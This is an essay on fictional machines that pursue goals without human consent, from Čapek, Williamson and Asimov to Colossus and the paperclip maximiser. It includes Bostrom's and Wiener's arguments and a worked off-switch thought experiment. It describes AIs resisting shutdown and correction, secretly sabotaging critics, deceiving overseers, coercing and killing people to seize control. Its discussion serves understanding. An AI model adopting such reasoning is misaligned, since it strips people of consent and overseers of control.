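# Fictional machines that pursue goals without human consent, from HAL 9000 and Colossus to the present

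## What a cold optimiser is

A cold optimiser is a fictional machine that pursues a fixed goal by calculation and ignores whether the people affected agree. The character became familiar in the late 1960s through HAL 9000, the murderous computer aboard a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Colossus, a defence computer that seizes control of the world in a novel of 1966 and a film of 1970. Novelists, film-makers and game designers have used it ever since. Many of these machines claim to act out of care, and some defend their actions with a moral argument, although people usually remember them as emotionless and purely logical.

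Since at least 1960, mathematicians and philosophers have also used the cold optimiser outside fiction to explain how a machine could do enormous harm while doing exactly what its makers asked. Their version has no malice, which makes it harder to picture than a robot in revolt.

### Four parts

The character has an objective, the power to act on it, an indifference to consent, and a reason that it gives or withholds.

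The objective is the goal that somebody builds into the machine or tells it to pursue. The definition includes what the goal leaves out, because the machine disregards anything it was not told to consider. Power separates the character from an adviser. A computer that recommends conquering the world is still only an adviser unless it controls something, such as missiles, that would let it rule.

Consent means agreement by people who know what the machine proposes and can refuse. A crowd that cheers because the machine has lied to it or drugged it has not consented. A cold optimiser is indifferent to consent even when it knows exactly what people want and can predict their objections before they think of them. It considers those objections only when they get in its way.

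Two kinds of reason recur in the stories. One is paternalism, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Any robot that must not let people come to harm, like Isaac Asimov's, has a motive to do this. The other is the greater-good argument, that a larger benefit to humanity as a whole justifies harming or coercing some people. Other machines explain nothing, because the author gave them no voice or because an explanation would warn the victims. A machine that only calculates would act the same way whether or not it explained itself. But if a machine's reason is sincere and it cares about the people it coerces, "cold" may be the wrong word for it.

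### Rebels and haters

The robot that rises against its masters is a different and older character than the cold optimiser. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920, English version 1923), which introduced the word "robot", features an island factory that makes artificial workers by the million. The ordinary models have no feelings or wishes and obey even terrible orders. A newspaper in the second act reports that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, and the heroine, Helena, assumes that their commander told them to. The revolt, however, results from a change that Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, secretly made to the formula at Helena's wish, to make a few hundred robots more like people.

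One of these, Radius, smashes the statues, refuses to work and tells Helena that he wants no master. He then adds, "I want to be master over people." Gall sticks a needle into his hand and threatens him with the stamping mill, where the factory grinds faulty robots to powder. Radius trembles and his heart flutters like a human one, which makes Gall doubt that he is still a robot.

Radius complains about his rank. A cold optimiser would take orders from fools forever, as long as the orders did not interfere with its objective. Before Gall arrives, Radius also dares Helena to send him to the mill rather than make him work, which shows a pride that a cold optimiser would have no use for. The contrast is imperfect, though. In their manifesto, the robots call man a parasite and order all robots to kill everyone, but also to save the factories, railways and mines and then go back to work, so they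 still pursue their makers' objective after rebelling against them. The English text is also an imperfect guide to Čapek. According to Seton Hill University's web page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the translator Paul Selver merged two robot characters into one and considerably toned down the ending.

A machine that hates is also different from a cold optimiser. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), keeps five people alive to torture them, which a cold optimiser would not bother to do.

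### A calculation about war deaths

Suppose a government builds a machine, gives it control of the world's weapons and instructs it only to keep the number of deaths in war as low as possible. The machine forecasts 1,000 war deaths over the coming decade if it leaves every country free, and 10 if it occupies them all. It ranks plans only by expected war deaths, so it chooses occupation. Because the ranking ignores freedom, the machine would occupy the world even to reduce expected deaths from 11 to 10.

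The designers could account for freedom by adding a penalty, *w*, measured in deaths, for each person who lives under occupation. With a million people in the countries concerned, the free world still scores 1,000, while occupation scores 10 + 1,000,000*w*. Occupation loses as soon as *w* exceeds 0.00099, which amounts to treating the subjection of about 1,010 people as equal to one death. Even this very small weight on freedom is enough to reverse the decision. The designers of the first machine produced a tyrant because they forgot to include freedom in the score, even if they valued it.

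A machine that gives weight to freedom can still act without consent. If the forecast for the free world rises to 5,000 deaths, a machine with *w* at 0.001 sends in the troops, because it scores occupation at only 1,010. A machine that required consent would reject the plan once people had refused it, whatever the totals.

The original machine takes refusal into account only through the deaths that resistance causes. Suppose people resist the occupation and the fighting kills another 200. Occupation now leads to 210 deaths, still fewer than the 1,000 without it, so the machine still chooses it. But the machine has every reason to reduce the 200 deaths from fighting, and it can do so by disarming people, censoring them, or concealing the plan until nobody can fight it. If it expected resistance to kill more than 990, it would leave the world free, and an observer might well mistake that for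 respect for people's refusal.

### The off switch

Some years later the government regrets all this and tries to switch the machine off. The machine recalculates and expects that without it the countries will go free and 1,000 people will die. If it locks the operators out and five people die in the struggle, the total will be 15, so it locks them out. It never valued its own existence and stays on only as a means to its objective.

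To check this, suppose instead that the operators have built a better machine, which would hold war deaths to 8. Switching the old machine off would then lead to 8 deaths and leaving it on would lead to 10, so it ought to help the operators switch it off. Radius, who fears the stamping mill, would not be comforted to learn that a superior Radius was ready to replace him.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a rational agent will not change its top goal if it expects the change to make that goal less likely to be achieved. This is because it judges every option by the goal it has now. Switching the agent off is the extreme case, since it would then have no goal at all. Bostrom offered the argument partly as reassurance that a friendly machine would have no reason to become unfriendly, but the same reasoning implies that a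 machine would also keep a mistaken goal.

The argument that a machine would resist being switched off holds only under certain conditions. Bostrom applies it to a machine with one definite top goal, and concedes that people, with their competing drives, may not have one. The machine must also understand what the switch does and have some way to guard it. Designers could write deference to the operators into the objective, though they would then have to get that wording right too.

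Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models, the systems behind chatbots. She may be right, but the off-switch argument doesn't assume that a machine has such a will. It depends on whether a given machine plans towards a single fixed goal, which only examining the machine can settle.

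### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the field of cybernetics, gave this warning four decades before Bostrom. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the reassuring belief of his day that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, so they can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past play between games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

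Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including national survival. The imaginary war-deaths machine fails in the same way, because its score is the number of deaths avoided.

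Wiener drew the general lesson from old tales in which magic takes people at their word. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns, because he does not know the charm that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and soon an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener adds the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, which fits less well, since that genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him and belongs with the haters. His own modern example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use such machines had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really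 desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener feared that these machines would be too fast and that their owners would not know when to intervene. People then lose the chance to refuse, even though the machines don't fight back and no one takes that chance away. Wiener compared the owners to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

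He stayed closer to Čapek in holding that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and gave the example of clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. Bostrom disagrees. He writes that people are rarely willing slaves, but that a machine far cleverer than any person could have service as its highest goal and no wish to liberate itself. If he is right, obedience would not make such a machine safe either, because the outcome would depend on what it obeys.

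### The paperclip maximiser

In Bostrom's deliberately silly example, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to correct it and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom notes that such a powerful intellect could kill, persuade or block its opponents. A cold optimiser would choose whichever method used the fewest resources.

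The goal is deliberately silly because, as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an entry on the thought experiment, points out, paperclips carry little emotional weight, whereas curing cancer or winning wars carries a great deal. Some readers will find the war-deaths machine defensible, since 990 people are alive because of it, but nobody will feel that way about a machine that makes paperclips. When the goal has no merit, it is easier to see that a very intelligent machine needs no sensible purpose. Bostrom also describes a subtler failure, the "false utopia", in which the machine brings about a world that people might now think desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

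Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, turned the thought experiment into a game, *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is the machine. He released it on 9 October 2017. He told GamesBeat, in *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that such games give direct experience of being "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". The game begins with one button that makes one paperclip. *2017*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, puts the number of players at two million and describes how they sell clips, buy wire and soon run short of computing power, which depends on how much humans trust them. Players earn trust by doing good, such as curing male-pattern baldness (20 units of trust) or achieving world peace (12 units).

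The machine then releases the HypnoDrones, an advertising technology that, according to Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, places the world under complete AI domination. It turns the Earth and then the rest of the universe into about thirty septendecillion paperclips (a three followed by fifty-five zeros). The cures and peace it had provided were real, but a machine's good deeds are poor evidence of its objective. People welcomed these benefits without knowing what their trust would allow the machine to do, so they never consented to what followed.

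Almost everything on the screen relates to paperclips. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* watched public demand reach 886 per cent and could not tell what this meant for the world at large. Late in the game, the player launches self-replicating probes, some of which drift away from the mission and attack the others. The player must destroy these copies of the machine because they now pursue a different goal, which makes Bostrom's abstract point about goals vivid.

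The player may not fully become the machine. Schmalzer (2020), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, argues that the design leads people to think like a computer, but that player and computer also withdraw from each other, which makes the game partly a critique of how people deal with computers. Players also have a human motive that Bostrom's machine lacks. Lantz himself says they chase the number because it is fun to make it go up.

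The emotionless optimiser is clearest in a few sentences of Bostrom's philosophy. His machine has no voice, past or colleagues, and a film-maker can seldom leave out all three. HAL 9000, Colossus and their successors may be cold in the same sense or may only speak calmly, depending on the details of each story.

### Four questions for each machine

Four questions help to compare these machines. The first is who set the goal, since blame falls differently when a machine carries out a government's order to the letter than when it has rewritten its own instructions. The second is what anyone told the people who would have to live with the result. In *Universal Paperclips*, they hear about the cures but not the drones. The third is whether those people had a way to refuse, such as a switch, a vote or a way out, and whether it worked when they tried it. The fourth is what reason the machine gives,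 if any, and whether it would have acted differently without that reason.

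## The humanoids and the Machines: protection without consent, 1947–1950

Two decades before HAL 9000, American science fiction had machines that took over people's lives to look after them. The editor John W. Campbell published two such stories in his magazine: Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in July 1947 and Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" in June 1950. The machines in both have orders to keep people from harm, and they end up in charge because they follow those orders. Williamson wrote this outcome as horror, while Asimov wrote it as close to a happy ending.

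### The perfect mechanicals

"With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947; also in Silverberg's anthology *Men and Machines*) begins with Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town and owes money to the bank. Walking home one afternoon, he comes across a new showroom, the Humanoid Institute. In the original printing, its window advertises perfect mechanicals made "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which the humanoids call their Prime Directive. They are small, black and graceful, and a single brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all. One tells Underhill that they have already eliminated unhappiness on many other worlds.

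Almost at once, a humanoid asks him to sign over all his property to the Institute in exchange for its service. When he refuses, it tells him that he has no real choice and that the assignment is a legal formality, the most efficient way they have found to wind up private businesses. He keeps refusing. The bank calls in his loans, the humanoids give away toys while he is trying to sell them, and the courts, where every judge and lawyer now has a humanoid assistant, soon evict him from his premises.

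At home his wife, Aurora, has accepted a free trial of a humanoid. Underhill orders it out, and it replies that it cannot leave unless she asks it to. Later she does want it gone, but nobody can end the trial. When she asks her husband in tears whether they can ever get rid of the machines, a humanoid answers that the humanoids' function is to serve all men, forever.

The humanoids have stopped Underhill's wife from cooking, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They have taken away her needles, her sweets and her novels, which dealt with unhappy people in dangerous situations. Her son has lost his football and skates. Underhill cannot open a window in case he falls out, or run a bath in case he drowns. When he asks sarcastically whether he might have wooden blocks to play with, a humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and offers plastic ones. His daughter Gay, who wanted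 to be a great musician, gives up the violin although nobody has forbidden it, because she sees no use in practising when her new teachers play so much better than she ever will.

### How "guard" defeats "obey"

As worded, the Prime Directive also requires obedience, so a humanoid that Aurora ordered to return her needles ought to hand them over. Williamson never states which duty comes first, but the humanoids act as if protection outranked obedience. Asimov had ranked the duties in his Three Laws of Robotics, set out in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. In *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the two writers, Stoddard (2006)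 argues that Williamson's slogan makes the same basic points more briefly.

The clause forbidding harm through inaction causes most of the trouble. A robot that only had to avoid injuring people could let Aurora sew, but one that must also prevent injury has to consider whether she might hurt herself with the needle. Suppose an afternoon's sewing carries a one in a hundred million chance of a fatal infection. Most people would call that safe, but a machine that ranks protection strictly above obedience must stop her, however strongly she objects. Almost everything people do carries some such risk, so the duty to obey covers only requests that involve no risk at all, such as Aurora asking a humanoid to cook dinner or do her nails.

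A designer could avoid this by setting a level of risk below which the machines must obey orders, or by counting the loss of choice as a harm in itself. The inventor of the humanoids did neither. His machines also promise to make people happy, but protection this strict makes people miserable, and since the machines cannot relax it, they alter the people instead.

### Sledge and his immunity

The inventor is Aurora's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge. As a young physicist on Wing IV, he discovered rhodomagnetism, a fictional force that can split heavy atoms at a distance, and published the mathematics without realizing that it described a weapon. The war that followed ruined the planet. Sledge lost his faith in people and set out to build machines that could "save men from themselves". He based their central brain on the Prime Directive and designed it to defend the Directive against human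 selfishness and fanaticism. He did not consider that a reasonable person might one day want to change the Directive.

Sledge found out when a stranger crossed the mountains and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he was grinning in bed with no memory of the attempt, whispering that he liked the humanoids because they made men happy. They told Sledge that many others had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the Directive. He toured the planet and found people sitting idle. The humanoids had forbidden science, because laboratories could produce something dangerous, and had put every means of suicide out of reach.

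Sledge then tried to rewrite the Directive. He thought he was safe because he had built the humanoids so that none could touch him, come near him or limit his freedom unless he asked. When he reached for the crucial relays, they overpowered him anyway and sent him into exile. As in the off-switch argument, they judged the change by the goal they already had, and concluded that Sledge had become as dangerous as any other man.

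In Two Rivers, Sledge and Underhill secretly build a weapon to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away. They aim it and switch it on, but the humanoids across the alley keep building. One breaks the lock and cheerfully explains that they used equipment taken from the would-be assassin to learn how to shield the brain. They had known about the weapon all along and let Sledge finish it because they will eventually need its energy source to serve people on every world.

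Sledge collapses, and the humanoid does not move when Underhill tells it to get a doctor. It explains that the threat to the Directive is over, so Sledge's immunity applies again and forbids it to help or hinder him. It agrees to make the call once Underhill asks for the doctor on his own behalf. But the machines treat Sledge only after he whispers, gasping on the floor, that there is no time and gives up his immunity. They put the survival of the Directive first, then Sledge's right to refuse, and then his health, which is a stranger order than the slogan suggests. Sledge had evidently known how to build a machine that would leave a man alone, even if he died as a result, but had given only himself that protection.

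The next day Sledge is in hospital with a bandaged head. The humanoids say they have removed a tumour that made him imagine he was their inventor. He now believes them, and thinks whoever designed them did a wonderful job. Underhill had told a humanoid that they were choking the life out of mankind. It answered that his attempt to break the Directive proved he could not tell good from evil, which meant that no refusal could ever count. Underhill now assures the machine driving him home that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him.

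*Jack Williamson*, an essay on David Brin's website, describes the horror as our creations betraying us "by doing exactly what they had been told". Williamson's story came thirteen years before Wiener gave the same warning. The humanoids are colder than they sound, since the distress they cause never makes them doubt the Directive, but their service is real. They cook, heal and clean, and they want nothing for themselves except the means to keep doing so.

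### The bomb and the crib

Williamson traced the story to the atomic bomb and to his own early childhood. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote it immediately after the Second World War, from a general feeling that well-intended inventions might prove disastrous in the long run. He also had an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand the radiation and extreme temperatures that threatened the man. That fragment gave him his theme, that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. The bomb's influence is clear in the finished story, in which Sledge publishes a few pages of apparently harmless physics, sees a planet burn, and builds the humanoids to make amends.

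The other source was the crib Williamson's father built for him on a remote ranch in the Sierra Madre in Mexico, where Williamson spent his first three years. His mother feared kidnappers and mountain lions there, and she kept him in the crib too long because scorpions crawled over the mud floor. He called it a psychological prison and remembered feeling overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them.

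Unlike the bomb, the crib explains why the humanoids are kind, but it is the weaker evidence. Williamson said he recognised the connection only much later, and he was answering an interviewer who had just suggested a psychoanalytic reading. He had undergone two years of psychoanalysis before writing the story and still considered himself a Freudian, so he was predisposed to agree. Still, his mother and the humanoids were both guarding against real dangers, scorpions in her case and knives in theirs.

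### *The Humanoids*

Campbell wanted a sequel, and Williamson wrote *The Humanoids* (1948), a novel in which the machines use a drug instead of surgery to subdue people who resist. Campbell had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on telepathy and similar powers at Duke University, and suggested that such powers might defeat the humanoids. Williamson doubted that anything could destroy a perfect machine. He told McCaffery that he had first intended a tragedy in which the humanoids acquired the powers themselves and used them to brainwash everybody. The last pages would have taken the viewpoint of people who now believed they were happy.

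Williamson said that the novel's ending was ambiguous, and that no two reviewers read it the same way in the reviews he saw from about fifty newspapers. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a notice of a 1996 reissue, finds the novel more hopeful than the original story. Stoddard cannot decide whether Williamson means the favourable ending seriously or as grim irony, like the end of Orwell's *1984*. In *Wonder's Child*, a 1983 interview with Tibbetts, Williamson said that the original story had made the same point more effectively, though he did not think ambiguity was a bad thing.

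The reviewers had a hard task because someone who praises the humanoids after treatment uses the same words as someone who has freely come to like them. A reader who sees events only through the convert's eyes cannot tell the two apart. The short story avoids this difficulty because Underhill keeps his own mind to the end. He knew Sledge before the operation and can see that Sledge's contentment came from the surgery.

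### The Machines

Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the older kind of plot in which artificial beings turn on their makers. According to Stoddard, he thought the fear of robots came from ignorance and superstition and was driven by the self-interest of the rich and powerful. In "The Evitable Conflict", business executives have this fear, and Asimov does not side with them.

The story is set in 2052, when four great computers, the Machines, run the economies of the world's four regions. They have the same sort of brain as Asimov's robots and obey the same Three Laws. They have ended famine and unemployment, but small things are going wrong. According to LitCharts' study guide *I, Robot*, the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden are producing too little, and a hydroponics plant is laying people off. When Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator,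 asks the Machines why, they reply, "The matter admits of no explanation," as quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*. Nobody can check their workings for him, because earlier computers helped to build them and no human can follow the whole design.

Byerley visits the four regions and notices that the trouble is repeatedly connected to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful executives who oppose planning by the Machines. For example, a Northern company with links to the Society runs the Almaden mines and is selling them to a group of Spaniards. Byerley concludes that the Society's members are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he proposes to suppress the Society.

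He puts this to Susan Calvin, whom *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) introduces as the first great practitioner of robot psychology. She tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have worked out that humanity would suffer without them, so anyone who tries to get rid of them threatens to harm humanity. They therefore protect themselves by arranging small setbacks that deprive their opponents of money and influence. They keep quiet about it because the truth would provoke anger and resistance.

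Calvin's explanation requires a change to the First Law. As Asimov first wrote it, the law forbids a robot to injure any human being, and a man whom a Machine has manoeuvred out of business could fairly claim to have been injured. Calvin supposes that the Machines now apply the law to "humanity" instead of "a human being", which Asimov later made a separate rule, the Zeroth Law. The Machines may then harm one person to spare the rest something worse. Williamson's humanoids had already allowed themselves nearly the same exception. One of them reassures Underhill that they cannot injure anybody, "unless to prevent greater injury to another".

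The change also gives self-protection a higher priority. The Third Law puts a robot's survival last, but a Machine that believes humanity depends on it has a First Law reason to survive. The humanoids defend themselves for the same reason. As Stoddard points out, their directive doesn't include self-preservation, but they could not serve or guard anyone if they ceased to exist.

Byerley is horrified at the thought that humanity has lost any say in its future. Calvin answers that it never had any, because people have always had to do what survival required under environmental and economic forces they did not control. She says the Machines can manage the Earth's resources better than people ever did, so nobody needs to fight over them any more.

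Part of this argument is persuasive. People do not consent to famines either, and Byerley's own plan to suppress a political association was hardly gentler than arranging a few losses at a mercury mine. But the Machines single out their critics, which a famine does not do, and they hide it. Under the old forces, people could at least discover what was happening to them and organise against it. The Machines' opponents lose their influence for trying to do that.

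### Horror and happy ending

Neither Williamson's humanoids nor Asimov's Machines obtain consent, but the Machines fall further short of it because people do not know what they are doing. Underhill knows exactly what the humanoids want. They show him the contract, accept that he has not signed it, and ruin him in open court, and he catches them in a lie only at the end. The executives in Asimov's story do not know that a contest is going on, and even Byerley learns of it only because Calvin guesses.

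The Machines seem kinder than the humanoids largely because they direct an economy, so a person could live a whole life under them and still be free to cook, drive or play the violin. The humanoids supervise people in their own homes. Williamson also shows the change through a man who loses his business and his friend, whereas Asimov shows it through a head of state and a robot expert, who hear about the layoffs from regional officials. The Machines might seem harsher if the hero of "The Evitable Conflict" were the owner of the mercury mines.

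Both stories contain an expert who trusts the rules. When the first humanoids came to life, Sledge was sure that he had made something free from any possible choice of evil. Calvin is just as sure that the Three Laws will keep the Machines benevolent. Sledge goes out to look at the results and comes back appalled. Asimov never overturns Calvin's confidence, but nobody in the story can inspect the Machines, so the reader has only her word that they are benevolent.

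In 2018 the Libertarian Futurist Society gave Williamson's story a Prometheus Hall of Fame award, which honours classic fiction in favour of freedom. Stoddard, who wrote the society's appreciation of the story, had set out the political reading in detail in an earlier essay. He sees the humanoids as the socialist state, which abolishes private enterprise and replaces it with a single productive system of its own. He sees the Machines as the planned economy as its supporters imagined it, with the executives who resist them as parasites whom the planners humanely neutralise. He notes that the Northern Region, where the Society for Humanity is based, contains the countries with the strongest tradition of economic freedom.

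Much in the texts supports Stoddard, including a character in *The Humanoids* who defends the rights and dignity of each individual. The allegory is untidy, though. Stoddard also lists the Soviet Union as part of the Northern Region, and the humanoids arrive as a private company with a showroom, glossy brochures and large bank deposits. They drive Underhill out of business partly by offering a better product for free, so he could as easily be the victim of a monopoly as of a government ministry. Williamson had more than government in mind. He told Tibbetts that the humanoids were a metaphor for society as a whole, which limits the individual more and more as technology comes to drive it, and he told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

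*Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard's appreciation for the award, also treats "With Folded Hands" as a reply to Asimov's robots, one that takes their benevolence for granted and looks at it from another angle. Williamson could have been replying to the robot stories of the early 1940s, which Campbell had published in the same magazine, but not to "The Evitable Conflict", which came out three years after "With Folded Hands". When McCaffery asked where the idea came from, Williamson mentioned the bomb and the abandoned astronaut but not Asimov.

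Other readers divide much as Williamson and Asimov did. Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson*, which introduces a radio version of the story, describes the humanoids as removing human choice in everything they think is bad for people. LitCharts sides with the Machines and attributes the Society for Humanity's hostility to the irrational fear that leads people into mistakes throughout Asimov's book. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the central idea of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable thinking about the future.

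A recent article in Deseret News (2026) gives a warier account of the story. It lists what the Machines have achieved, asks why everyone should not trust them if the world government does, and then says they are starting to glitch. It looks that way to Byerley at the beginning, but by the end he has learned that the Machines are working as they intend to, and that the delayed canal and the missing mercury were part of the plan.

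## Colossus and the defence computers after it

D. F. Jones, a British author who had served in the Royal Navy, created Colossus in his 1966 novel of the same name, and Joseph Sargent directed the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). In both, the American government builds a computer to prevent war, gives it control of the nuclear arsenal and makes sure that nobody can take that control back. Colossus enforces its rule with nuclear missiles and announces it on every television channel, whereas Asimov's Machines steer the world almost unnoticed by arranging small losses at a mercury mine.

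### Why a government would give up the switch

By the 1960s a ballistic missile could fly between the United States and the Soviet Union in about half an hour. Each country tried to deter an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. But retaliation saves nobody once the enemy's missiles are on their way, so a president might hesitate. He might also be dead already. An enemy who expected this could gamble on striking first, but not against a machine that was certain to retaliate. Such a machine could not have an override, because a spy could use it and an enemy could threaten or bribe the person in charge of it.

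From 1958 the American SAGE computer network combined radar reports of approaching bombers and helped to direct fighters towards them, but people still decided whether an alarm was real. In October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon and reported a missile attack. Officers doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

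In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general sends bombers against the Soviet Union, triggering a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can disarm. The University of Sydney's review *Colossus (1970)* (2022) treats Colossus, a computer without the emotions, psychosis or stupidity of its human masters, as Hollywood's answer to that film. The President in *The Forbin Project* makes the same case to the world in a speech transcribed in *Overview — Colossus* (2019). He says Colossus knows no fear, hate or envy, cannot lose its temper, and cannot act unless there is a threat.

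His case is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an attacker counts a successful surprise attack as a gain of 1 and its own destruction as a loss of 20. Attacking then has a negative expected value whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 21, about 4.8 per cent. A president who would retaliate half the time deters that attacker as well as a computer that always would. The computer is a better deterrent only against an enemy who is almost sure of escaping retaliation or hardly minds being destroyed, and nobody can stop it if it makes a mistake.

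In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a tongue-in-cheek series from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, David Pynadath attributes Colossus's lack of an off switch to who funded it. HAL 9000 comes from a space programme, and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions. Colossus comes from a military programme whose designers worried about Soviet interference, so they sealed it in a mountain with its own reactor and a moat of radiation. These defences also prevented the designers from shutting it down. Kirkus Reviews (1967) singled out the novel's key phrase, that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it has started.

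Colossus's inventor, Charles Forbin, has misgivings from the beginning of the novel. EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* describes a colleague suggesting that scientists be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replying that non-scientists should be required to read it. In the film, Forbin is more confident. He tells the press that Colossus cannot initiate a new thought, which is close to the belief Wiener attacked in 1960. He recommends *Frankenstein* to scientists only after the machine has executed two of his staff.

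### The other system

In the film, Colossus displays a warning that there is another system only minutes after it starts running. The Soviet Union has built a defence computer called Guardian, and American intelligence had not realised what it was. Forbin runs a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds, and it finishes in 6.45. He tells the President that the computer has become about 200 times more powerful and that everything is working as expected except the part that simulates learning. As long as that part sticks to the machine's assigned problems, he has no complaints. In the commentary *Colossus and the Singularity*, Fehlinger (2001) considers this understatement almost a lie.

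Colossus demands a link to Guardian, and Forbin persuades the President to allow it because the Americans may learn something about the Soviet machine. The computers start with the multiplication table, reach calculus in under an hour and then devise a language that nobody else can read. The American and Soviet leaders worry about their secrets and cut the line, against the advice of Forbin and his Soviet counterpart, Kuprin. When the leaders refuse to restore it, each computer fires a missile at the other's country.

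The leaders give in too late to save both targets. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys a Soviet oil installation and the neighbouring town, killing hundreds of thousands of people according to *Overview — Colossus*. In the novel, the machines stop both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, the Soviet government blames a meteorite and the American government invents a failed missile test, so the public does not learn that the computers have started using their weapons.

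### Forbin under guard

Forbin and Kuprin meet in Rome to plan their resistance. Soviet agents kill Kuprin on the machines' orders, and Forbin goes home to live under cameras and microphones. His secretary arrives at six in the morning to read him the schedule Colossus has written, which includes half a grapefruit, three strips of bacon and an ounce and a half of grape jelly. He gains a little privacy by pretending that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires a woman. When he says every night, it points out that it had not asked what he wanted, and they settle on four. Fehlinger notices that the light on the bedroom camera goes off when Markham arrives, so Colossus apparently keeps the agreement. The couple use the time to plot against it.

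Two of Forbin's programmers, Fisher and Johnson, try to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Colossus has them shot in front of its cameras and tells Forbin during a game of chess. Meanwhile, the two governments secretly replace the triggers in their warheads with fakes. Colossus has been watching, just as Williamson's humanoids had known about Sledge's weapon. It explodes two of the missiles in their silos as a lesson, killing thousands. Jones's original novel is harsher still, with Colossus answering the sabotage by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

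Fehlinger correctly argues that every one of these killings in the film retaliates for some human provocation, but the provocations are all attempts to refuse Colossus's control. People cut the link, meet in private, try to crash the computer and try to disarm the missiles, and each time someone dies. Colossus also acts more like an optimiser than a judge, because it doesn't punish equal offences equally. Forbin and Kuprin attend the same meeting, but only Kuprin dies for it, because the machines no longer need him.

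### The broadcast as an argument

Near the end of the film, Colossus, now merged with Guardian, introduces itself to the world as the voice of world control. Together with what it tells Forbin, its speech makes roughly this argument:

1. The makers of Colossus wanted it to prevent war, and it has done so.
2. People are their own worst enemy, so Colossus must restrain them.
3. It had to kill thousands to establish control, and this will prevent millions of deaths later.
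4. Under its absolute authority, famine, overpopulation and disease will end.
5. In return people must obey, and those who disobey will die.
6. They lose nothing but pride, because freedom is an illusion and a machine is a less humiliating master than another human being.
7. In time they will defend Colossus out of self-interest, and even love it.

The claim about peace depends on what counts as war. No countries are fighting at the end of the film, but none were fighting nuclear wars at the start either. The only nuclear missiles that go off are the ones the machines launch or detonate. If the Americans had destroyed a Soviet town to get a telephone line restored, people would have called it an act of war. Colossus can report success because its objective apparently covers wars between governments but not its own attacks on them.

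The President's reassurance that Colossus would act only against a threat does little to limit it. If people are their own worst enemy, there is always a threat, and Colossus is always free to act. Strange Horizons describes the film in much this way, saying that world peace requires control over humanity because humanity is the main source of war. That diagnosis is reasonable, given that people have built thousands of nuclear weapons. It supports some restraint, such as a treaty or fewer missiles, but a further argument is needed to show that Colossus must impose the restraint and that nobody may restrain Colossus in turn.

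Colossus justifies its killings as serving the greater good. Suppose it has killed 300,000 people and a full nuclear war would kill 300 million. The killings save lives on average if they lower the chance of such a war by more than 0.1 percentage points, and many people during the Cold War would have put the danger far higher than that. Fehlinger accepts that, by Colossus's own reasoning, the killings do more good than harm.

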